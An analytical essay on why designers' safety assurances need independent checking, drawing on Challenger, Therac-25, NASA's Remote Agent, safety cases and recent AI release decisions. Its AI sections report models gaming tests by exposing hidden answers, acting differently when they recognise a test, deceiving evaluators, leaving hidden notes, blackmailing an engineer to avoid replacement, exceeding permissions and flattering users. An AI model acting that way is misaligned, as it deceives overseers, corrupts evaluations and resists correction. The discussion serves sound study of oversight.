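Lund later tried to explain to the commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He realised only several days later that the roles had switched. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and it was Kilminster who asked for the private discussion, so the burden of proof may have shifted without anyone deciding that it should.

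The shift in the burden of proof decided the outcome. McDonald told the Presidential Commission that the data were not conclusive but showed things going in the wrong direction. Data like that meant waiting for warmer weather if Thiokol had to show that the launch was safe, but flying if it had to show that the launch was unsafe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that it was unreasonable to demand proof that the seals would fail. Even on the day of the accident, only one joint failed and five held, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them.

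### Does Vaughan's account fit?

The normalisation of deviance explains much of what happened that night. Years of accepted damage had made launching the default, and Mulloy defended it with a rationale that dated from 1982. Vaughan also blames habit for the failure of Thiokol's engineers to compare temperature with damage across all the earlier launches. Two investigators did this after the accident and found a clear relationship. The engineers could have found it too, but they were hurrying to get a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. They divided the charts among themselves and faxed them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors that weakened the argument.

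Vaughan's theory is weaker at explaining why Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Boisjoly and Thompson plainly did not regard this launch as normal. She argues that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct, largely because the managers followed NASA's rules. The sociologist Peter Meiksins found her book mostly persuasive, but in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision* (1997) he replied that this argument "tends to assume what needs to be proven", since people can follow the rules and still act in bad faith. He added that she had little access to events inside Thiokol, where worry about the rings may have been greater than her sources showed. He also thought she could have made more of a customer's power over a contractor.

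The commission had given that power more weight. It concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. *The Challenger Accident* also defends Marshall's managers, who said that they had studied the joints for years and sincerely thought them safe. But the same chapter records Ray's and Miller's warnings, which makes it harder to say that everyone came to accept the problem together.

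Vaughan and the commission agree on more than this argument suggests. Vaughan explains why flying with damaged O-rings seemed normal, and the commission explains why Thiokol's managers had a reason to stop resisting when NASA pushed back. Both influences could have affected an honest person. Neither Vaughan nor the commission could establish what the four managers privately believed, and Leveson warns that hindsight makes a danger seem more obvious than it was at the time.

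### A score that depends on the rules

At Thiokol the two sides disagreed about what the O-rings would do. People can also agree about what a system did and still judge it differently. This happened in June, when METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR measures a model's "time horizon". It gives the model more than a hundred software tasks, times how long skilled people need for each, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that it does not mean the model works for two hours without stopping.

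GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code in its draft submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the plausible range was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

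Each way of scoring can be defended. A customer who wants working software has little use for a program that only passes the tests, and would count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do to a company's computers might learn more from the cheating than from the honest attempts, because finding and exploiting a hidden weakness is itself a skill. But 270 hours is not a reliable measure of the model's ability to do the assigned work, since a model that stole an answer may not have been able to produce it. OpenAI could reasonably add that the wording matters, since METR itself believes prompts and task instructions affect how often a model cheats.

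METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test results that OpenAI had shared, so its judgement relied partly on information from the model's designer.

The model's misconduct included attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents. It said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI could present the same drop as an improvement. METR does not think ordinary pre-release tests can show which explanation is right, because an evaluator would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

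## Why is a designer's assurance not enough?

Even an honest designer with no deadline and no money at stake can give an assurance that is wrong, because several steps separate what the designer intends from what the system does. The designer starts with an intention, such as sparing office staff the trouble of arranging meetings. Someone turns it into a specification of what the system must do, such as keep calendars free of clashes. Programmers or a training procedure turn the specification into a working system. The system then runs under real conditions, with users, data and hardware that the designer did not choose.

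Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. The specification can omit something the designer took for granted, as NASA's did for the Mars Polar Lander. The code can depart from the specification, and a system that passes every test can meet a condition in use that nobody tested. A designer who says "we built it to be safe" may be describing the intention truthfully, but an overseer still needs separate evidence about each later step. The designer often knows least about what happens in use.

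### What AECL told the hospitals

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company. It treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government files.

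An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam from switching on in an unsafe state. AECL left much of this work to software in the Therac-25. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without explaining the figure.

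In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it out. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. Still says in *Fatal Dose* that AECL also phoned to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, that July, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It altered the switch and told customers that this had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. In December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. When the hospital enquired, AECL sent two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused them, and added that there had apparently been no similar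 cases. Leveson and Turner quote the hospital's physicist, who later wrote that the staff had not believed in an overdose because of the extra safety devices and the claimed improvement. They had looked for other causes, and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad.

### Eight seconds in Tyler

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she needed "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up to correct the letter, then returned to the bottom of the screen, where a message indicated that the beam was ready. When she switched it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one she had requested. The machine often paused like this, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient's prescribed dose was 180 rads, but simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. He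 died five months after the accident.

The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. The program was supposed to detect any corrections the operator made during that time, but because of a coding mistake it checked only at the start. If she finished a correction within the eight seconds, one part of the program kept the beam settings for X-rays while another moved the turntable into position for electrons. The program does not seem to have compared the beam settings with the turntable's position.

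AECL's engineers tested the Therac-25 for a day but could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died in May. Operators had little reason to suspect an overdose. According to *The Operator Interface*, one operator testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

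Fritz Hager, the physicist in Tyler, took the machine out of use and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. They found that it depended on how fast she typed. An AECL engineer rang the next day to say he couldn't reproduce it, and Hager told him to type faster. Two days after the accident, AECL measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own equipment.

Hager's demonstration ended the claim that an overdose was impossible, but regulators and customers took much longer to get the machine changed. AECL first told hospitals to remove the key that moved the cursor up, without explaining the danger. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected to that letter, declared the machine defective in May 1986 and demanded a plan to correct it. In January 1987 a second patient in Yakima received an overdose from a different software fault. According to Leveson and Turner,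 the FDA then concluded that nobody could rely on the software alone. It called for a hardware interlock on the turntable and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment until the company finished its corrections. AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software did.

An FDA official who wrote about the case that year could not say that AECL had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new protections would prevent a catastrophe. The Therac-20 supports his reasoning. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found the Tyler mistake in that machine too, after noticing that its fuses blew whenever a new class of students began making unusual corrections. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so the mistake that killed patients in Tyler only blew fuses in Chicago. A hospital could not have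 judged whether either machine was safe from an assurance about the software alone.

### Letting software command a spacecraft

Unlike AECL, which resisted the people who questioned its machine, the NASA engineers who built an AI program called Remote Agent worked closely with their overseers. An unknown fault still stopped the program in flight. NASA had launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, and Remote Agent took command of the probe in May 1999 for one of these tests.

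Remote Agent reasoned from descriptions its engineers wrote of how the spacecraft worked, and wasn't a trained model. A planner turned goals into a plan, an executive issued the commands to carry it out, and a third component diagnosed equipment failures.

Remote Agent was a big change for spacecraft operators. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes the usual method. Ground staff wrote a long sequence of timed commands and often ran it on a simulator to predict how the spacecraft would respond. If they didn't like the prediction, they could revise the sequence before sending it. They then compared the spacecraft's behaviour with the prediction. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, and chose the commands on board, so operators had to approve the program without seeing the plans it would make.

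The first prototype automated as much as possible. Once its designers started working with operators, they changed it so that operators could set goals, send individual timed commands or do both at once. Operators could also correct the program's information, for example by telling it that a sensor was faulty.

The team ensured that a single command from the ground, or from the probe's own fault protection, would disable Remote Agent completely. The program could then endanger the probe mainly by using too much memory, communication capacity or computing time, or by issuing improper commands. The team tested the first risk by deliberately making the program use up those resources. To check for improper commands, engineers responsible for the probe's subsystems read through the commands that the program issued in normal scenarios. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1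 Remote Agent Experiment* that this tight control helped convince the mission's managers that they could easily recover the spacecraft.

The operators were least comfortable with the planner, so the team ran an identical copy on the ground to help predict what the one in space would do. Operators and designers also rehearsed the procedures twice. For further reassurance, the team intended to start with a 12-hour run using a plan made on the ground, and to let the program plan on board only after that worked.

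In March 1999 the managers added two conditions. Remote Agent must not switch off the camera, because they worried about thermal effects, and it could run the engine for only about 12 hours, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid. The designers replaced their six-day test with a two-day one that met both conditions. When an unrelated fault on the probe used up a week in May, the managers agreed to skip the 12-hour run and go straight to the two-day test.

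### The fault, and the fix that NASA left out

Soon after the test began on 17 May, the planner started searching for a plan differently from how it had on the ground, which worried its own designers. They traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that was not the same on the probe as in the ground tests. The plan was fine, but Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) admit in *Remote Agent Experiment* that their discomfort was surprisingly like that of autonomy's critics.

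At about seven the next morning, the controllers saw that Remote Agent had failed to switch off the ion engine. Two parts of the executive ran at the same time and exchanged signals, but the code had no safeguard to control the order. If the wrong part got ahead, each would wait indefinitely for the other. The probe was in no apparent danger, so the controllers gathered information about the fault before stopping the experiment. The team had found the cause by late afternoon. Nicola Muscettola, one of the designers, said in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth and never seen this bug.

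By then the experiment had met about 70% of its objectives. In roughly ten hours overnight, the team prepared and tested a six-hour scenario to meet the remaining objectives, along with a patch for the fault. The managers accepted the scenario but declined the patch because they thought it had not been tested enough. The ground runs suggested that the fault was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team had a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if it did.

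The managers chose to fly with a known fault although a fix was available, and the designers had often made the same choice themselves. From January 1999, a board of senior team members considered every proposed change to the program. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each fix altered software that had already gone through several rounds of testing, and there was less and less time to repeat the tests. The board often preferred to leave a bug in place and avoid the conditions that would trigger it. Nayak and colleagues call the managers' decision unsurprising and report no dispute over it.

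The six-hour run went ahead on Friday 21 May. A lost message left Remote Agent with incorrect information about the engine's state, but the error was harmless and the experiment met its remaining objectives. According to Bernard and colleagues, the team had known that lost messages could cause trouble and had decided that protecting against them was outside the scope of the experiment.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

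Suppose that a program has the same chance, *p*, of failing on every run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is less than 5%, a clean record would be surprising. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians therefore solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1% per run.

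A clean record can't rule out failure rates below the bound. If the true rate were one failure in 2,000 runs, there would be about a 22% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs. AECL would have needed about 300 billion runs without a failure to support its figure of 10⁻¹¹ by testing alone.

The bound also depends on the test runs resembling real use. Bernard and colleagues list the formal tests of Remote Agent, which total about 3,400.

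| Where the tests ran | What they used | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workstations | The planner only | About 269, for each of six releases |
| Low-fidelity test computers | The team's own simulators | More than 300, for each of six releases |
| A flight-type computer | The mission's official simulators | 10 |
| "Hotbench" | A flight-type computer and some spare flight hardware | 10, for each of two releases |
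| Main Deep Space 1 testbed | A flight-type computer and some spare flight hardware | 2 |

About 1,600 of these tests could not have found the fault, because they ran only the planner and the fault was in the executive. Most of the others repeated the same few hundred scenarios on successive versions, so they weren't independent. Only 22 used spare flight hardware. If only those counted, the upper bound would be about 13% per run instead of 0.1%.

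The true rate was probably much lower than 13%, since the cheaper tests provided some evidence. How much depends on how closely they resembled the flight. The team argued that Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with the rest of the software on every platform, so results from simple simulators should carry over. This argument was good for many kinds of behaviour, but weaker for a fault that depended on small differences in timing.

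The conditions in which a system is used can also change after it has been tested. The centre in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. By then the operator had learned to type faster, and fast typing triggered the fault. AECL's quality assurance manager once told customers that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. That figure was of little value to a hospital unless AECL knew how fast people had typed during those hours.

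### What is different about trained models

Engineers traced the Tyler overdoses and Remote Agent's freeze to particular mistakes in the code, but they can rarely do this with a trained model. The reward used in reinforcement learning acts as part of the model's specification, so when OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" personality favoured goblins, the training software worked as programmed. A designer could have checked every line of that software and truthfully reported that it was correct.

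It is also harder to show that a fix to an AI model has worked. AECL could point to the instruction it had changed, and a reviewer could reason about the effect. A developer who retrains a model changes many numerical weights at once, and usually needs further tests to learn whether the unwanted behaviour has gone and whether anything else has changed.

In those tests, a language model can pick up on signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them. Remote Agent's tests did not have this weakness, as the probe's asteroid file differed from the test copy by accident. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained models to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding information from users. Such actions became much rarer in tests, but the models also behaved better when they recognised a test, so some of the improvement may not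 carry over to ordinary use. In one experimental training run, the rate at which the model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Suppose a model passed 3,000 tests and recognised 20.6% of them as tests. If an overseer discarded those, about 2,380 would remain, and the upper bound would rise only from 0.10% to 0.13%. But researchers may miss some recognised tests, because they find them mostly by reading the model's written reasoning, and a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them. If it behaves well only when such signs are present, more tests of the same kind will lower the bound without making the model safer.

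Bengio and colleagues found that newer models recognise tests more often, and METR had a similar worry about successors to GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can make tests look more like real use, or study what models do once customers have them, but evidence from customer use comes too late to support a decision about the first release.

### When the designer is right

Still, designers usually understand a system better than anyone else does. The Remote Agent team found a timing fault on a distant spacecraft in less than a day, and outside reviewers could hardly have done it as fast. The hospital in Yakima had a physicist and a conscientious staff, but they had no way to examine the inside of the machine. At Tyler, Hager did find the fault, but only after a second accident and a lot of work with an operator who remembered exactly what she had typed.

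Overseers can also worry about the wrong part of a system. The Deep Space 1 staff worried most about the planner, which worked in flight, but the bug that stopped the experiment was in the executive. Their concern was reasonable, because the planner accounted for 233 of the project's 580 problem reports. But if they had refused to fly because of it, they would have prevented a successful experiment for a reason that turned out to be mistaken. Muscettola also made a fair point that the bug showed why the software was worth testing in space.

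Review also has drawbacks. The Remote Agent team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of its realistic testbeds, so requiring a full set of tests after every change would have left more known bugs unfixed. Regulators advised hospitals against routine use of the Therac-25 from February to August 1987, so they could not freely use a machine they had bought to treat cancer. The FDA recognised this problem and allowed treatment, with extreme caution, when a patient's need outweighed the risk.

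Bernard and colleagues add that nobody should expect an autonomous system to be completely predictable. They think operators can build confidence in the whole system from confidence in how each component behaves. This is a reasonable answer to someone who would reject any plan that nobody had seen before, but it is less convincing for the fault in the executive, which arose from an interaction between two parts. Bernard and colleagues also concede that no method existed for characterising what Remote Agent would do in new situations, which made it hard to say exactly where its correct behaviour ended.

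No designer could prove that a system will never fail, but overseers can ask the designer to explain what the system must not do, under which conditions the assurance holds, and why the evidence supports it.

### Turning an assurance into a safety case

Engineers set out those answers in a safety case, which Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. They start with a claim and the conditions under which it applies, then break the claim into smaller ones. For each smaller claim, they give evidence and argue that the evidence is sufficient. In a good case, they also raise and answer the strongest objections to their own conclusion.

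NASA's reasons for flying Remote Agent fit this form well, although its designers don't use the term. The claim was that the test would not endanger the probe. The conditions were that the program would control only certain subsystems, use the engine for no more than 12 hours and keep the camera on. The argument was that the program could cause harm only by using too many resources or issuing improper commands, and that ground controllers or the fault protection could disable it with one command. The team tested for the first danger and had engineers check for the second. One objection was that the planner might fail to produce a plan in time. An analysis of 88 tests suggested this would happen at about 0.5% of possible starting times, and the team had prepared a procedure for it.

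The claim about the probe's safety remained true when the executive froze. If the managers had relied on a claim that the software contained no serious bugs, the same fault would have proved it false. AECL's assurance that an overdose was impossible depended on that kind of claim, and its analysis had left out software errors. A hospital physicist who had seen the full argument could have noticed the omission and asked about it before anyone was hurt.

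AECL eventually found a more defensible way to handle software it could not fully analyse. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes a later study in which the company treated any combination of software faults as a single event, rather than trying to predict how they would arise. If the software had caused a problem, the company did not rely on the same software to limit the harm, so its safety argument depended on protection from outside the software.

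A safety case can still amount to no more than a long assurance. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, examined the aircraft's safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. That record was real evidence, but they used it as a reason not to look for more. The safety case became a paperwork exercise, and they missed serious dangers that had been in the design for decades.

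Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan see a similar danger in the safety cases that researchers have begun to propose for advanced AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they call it "paper safety" when a case merely confirms what the developer already believed. They mainly object that much of the AI work concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, so the argument becomes that the model is safe because the developer tested it and could not find a problem. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the case. They want AI developers to start the safety case at the beginning of development and keep revising it until they retire the system.

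They also criticise the reasoning in some published examples. One places evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. The Remote Agent tests show why such an argument matters, since 3,400 test results meant little until someone explained which tests resembled a flight.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects on more basic grounds that writing safety cases can harm a developer's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, gathered throughout development. This answers him in principle, but the Nimrod's safety case came from the engineering tradition they recommend, and it failed in much the way he fears. Following established methods more closely would probably improve AI safety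 cases, especially by making developers think about hazards before they train a model, but it would not make anyone look hard for evidence against their own design.

The inquiry proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name would not have helped much if the same people still assumed that the aircraft was safe. It helps more if a reviewer who did not design the system can reject the case, so rules about who approves a case, such as OpenAI's, matter as well as what the case contains. The case also has to change with the system, or it will describe a version that no longer exists, as Boeing's assessment of MCAS did.

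## How have AI companies decided when reviewers objected?

A reviewer can reject a safety case or just report a bad feeling about a model, but the company still has to decide how to respond. Outsiders know a fair amount about four such decisions. In each case, people the company had employed or hired to examine a model had doubts about it before release.

| | Bard, March 2023 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
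|---|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers found | It was not ready and could cause harm | Its behaviour felt slightly off | An early version schemed and deceived at high rates | It deceived users more than its predecessor and exceeded its authorised scope |
| What the designers answered | A limited experiment with guardrails was acceptable | Tests and user ratings looked good | Most of the trouble came from one fault, which further training had largely fixed | The model fell short of the company's standard |
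| Who decided | Senior leaders in product, research and business | OpenAI, which named nobody | Anthropic, whose chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer set the level of safeguards | OpenAI, whose head of safety systems explained the decision |
| What followed | Google launched it | OpenAI withdrew it within days | Anthropic released a changed model | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

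### Google's Bard

Google did much of the research behind modern chatbots, but it had no comparable product for consumers when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. By December its senior leaders had declared a "code red" and become willing to take more risk. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal, describes what followed, based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees.

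Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting that December of the group that checks products against the company's AI principles. She suggested that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. Child safety would still need 100%, but on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she thought 80 or 85% might be enough. Lowering a pass mark can be justified, for example if a higher score turns out to prevent little harm, but the reason Gennai gave was speed.

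Google then asked employees to try Bard, its new chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another asked it how to land a plane, and it regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. A third said that some of its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February 2023 an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts badly wrong.

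The next month, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

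An unnamed former employee later made a more serious allegation, that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses before sending the product up to the leadership, according to Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*. She and her accuser could be describing the same act, since adding risks to a document is also editing it. One would have to compare her team's evaluation with the analysis the leaders received to learn whether she strengthened or softened the warning.

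Google had a respectable argument for launching Bard: ChatGPT was already public, so people would have received bad advice from chatbots anyway, and some employees thought Bard was safer than its competitors. Google also told users that Bard was an experiment, but that warning would do little to protect a diver who followed its wrong instructions. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders chose the label partly because the public might forgive an experiment's faults.

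By Gennai's own account, the leaders who received her analysis ran product, research and business. This also weakens Google's position, because the people weighing her warning were largely those who wanted the product. Her reviewers had little authority to resist. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary, except those for research papers, some sensitive subjects and Google Cloud.

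Bloomberg, writing a month after the launch, did not report that anyone had been harmed by following Bard's advice. This is weak evidence in Google's favour, because people harmed this way seldom tell the company that made the chatbot.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave initial details a few days later and published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

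OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a new reward in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI put the update through automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, safety evaluations, and hands-on sessions that staff called "vibe checks". It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing the results with those for the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, though, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody at the hands-on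 sessions explicitly named sycophancy as the problem.

The measurements were good, but the reviewers were vaguely uneasy. OpenAI then launched because of the positive signals from users, and has since described that decision as "the wrong call".

The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that odd models are common during development and that testers can convince themselves a model is good or bad. It estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check before a release. A company that stopped every time a tester felt uneasy might release very little. OpenAI could also reverse this launch, whereas NASA could not reverse Challenger's.

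But the A/B test provided less independent evidence than it seemed to. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and judged the test by the same kind of ratings. If the model had learned to win approval by flattering people, it would have done well in both training and the test. The expert testers were the only people in the process likely to notice when users liked an answer that wasn't good for them.

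Under OpenAI's rules, the reviewers' unease also carried very little weight. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for model behaviour included avoiding it.

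By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, staff could see that the update was misbehaving. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects explanations from other employees. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Her comment explains why the model flattered people, but not why OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' doubts.

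The May account did address the launch decision, and OpenAI changed its rules in several ways:

- It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- It planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch.
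- It undertook to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance, because it expected users to notice little difference.

OpenAI's promise about blocking launches mattered most because it meant an expert tester's hunch could be enough to stop one. Previously, OpenAI had weighed such hunches against numbers. It did not explain how strong a hunch would have to be, and a rule specifying that would be hard to write.

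### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, to look for problems its own staff might have missed. Apollo examined an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through development, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) includes both the advice and Anthropic's response.

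Apollo put the snapshot in invented situations where deceiving its developers would help it reach a goal. The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. When Apollo asked it afterwards what it had done, it sometimes kept up the deception. It also tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself.

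Apollo advised against deployment because the snapshot deceived so often, not because of the damage it could do. It did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. It expected that the worms and notes would have achieved little in practice, and it found the snapshot worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier versions of Claude. A reviewer concerned only with immediate harm could have approved the snapshot on the same results.

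Anthropic largely accepted the findings, which matched what its own staff had seen. It thought most of the behaviour came from a fault it had not yet corrected when Apollo tested the snapshot. The snapshot obeyed harmful instructions far too readily when they appeared in the system prompt, the text in which a developer tells a model how to behave. Early versions would plan terrorist attacks if instructed to. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It put the dataset back, made several other corrections, and judged the problem largely solved.

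It also criticised the tests. Most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none simply asked it to be a helpful and honest assistant. Some details were crude, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", so the model might have behaved differently in a real office. These are fair reasons not to treat Apollo's rates as forecasts, but much weaker reasons to dismiss the comparison with earlier models. Anthropic itself called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

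Anthropic never ran Apollo's tests on the finished model. It relied on its own automated audits, which included similar scenarios, and believed the final version behaved roughly like other models already in use. A critic in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received such advice and did not bring Apollo back for the final evaluation. The critic thought companies that neither admit such risks nor take reasonable precautions were far worse.

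*Notes on Claude 4 System Card* also raises concern that Apollo did not test the final model. If the snapshot obeyed almost any harmful prompt, testers might have blamed that obedience for deception that had another cause. Correcting the obedience would then have left the other cause in place, and a test of the final model could have checked for this. *Notes* still considers Claude 4 quite unlikely to cause a catastrophe and sees some value in an early release, since it let anyone test the model.

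The finished model still showed some of the behaviour that had troubled Apollo. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. It blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails stated that its successor shared its values. Anthropic reported that such extreme actions were rare and hard to provoke in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones, and concluded that they were not a major new risk.

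Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had rejected, and it fixed at least one serious fault before release. But whether the released version would have satisfied Apollo is unknown, so it's too simple to say that Anthropic followed Apollo's advice. OpenAI had carried forward a good result from an earlier version of o1. Anthropic had even more reason to repeat the tests, because it was setting aside a bad result and claiming that its corrections had worked.

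Anthropic's formal process mainly concerned catastrophic misuse and autonomy, not this kind of finding. One internal team measured dangerous capabilities, another criticised its report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided how strong the safeguards had to be. The assessment that included Apollo's work was a first pilot, so Anthropic probably had no settled limit on how much deception was acceptable.

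### GPT-6.1 Astra

In early September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and described it as its most aligned model yet. As evidence, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported results from a new test the company had based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gave a model a difficult or impossible task and checked whether it exceeded its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded them 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute saw less reassuring behaviour in its own simulations, which were also run without the standard safeguards.

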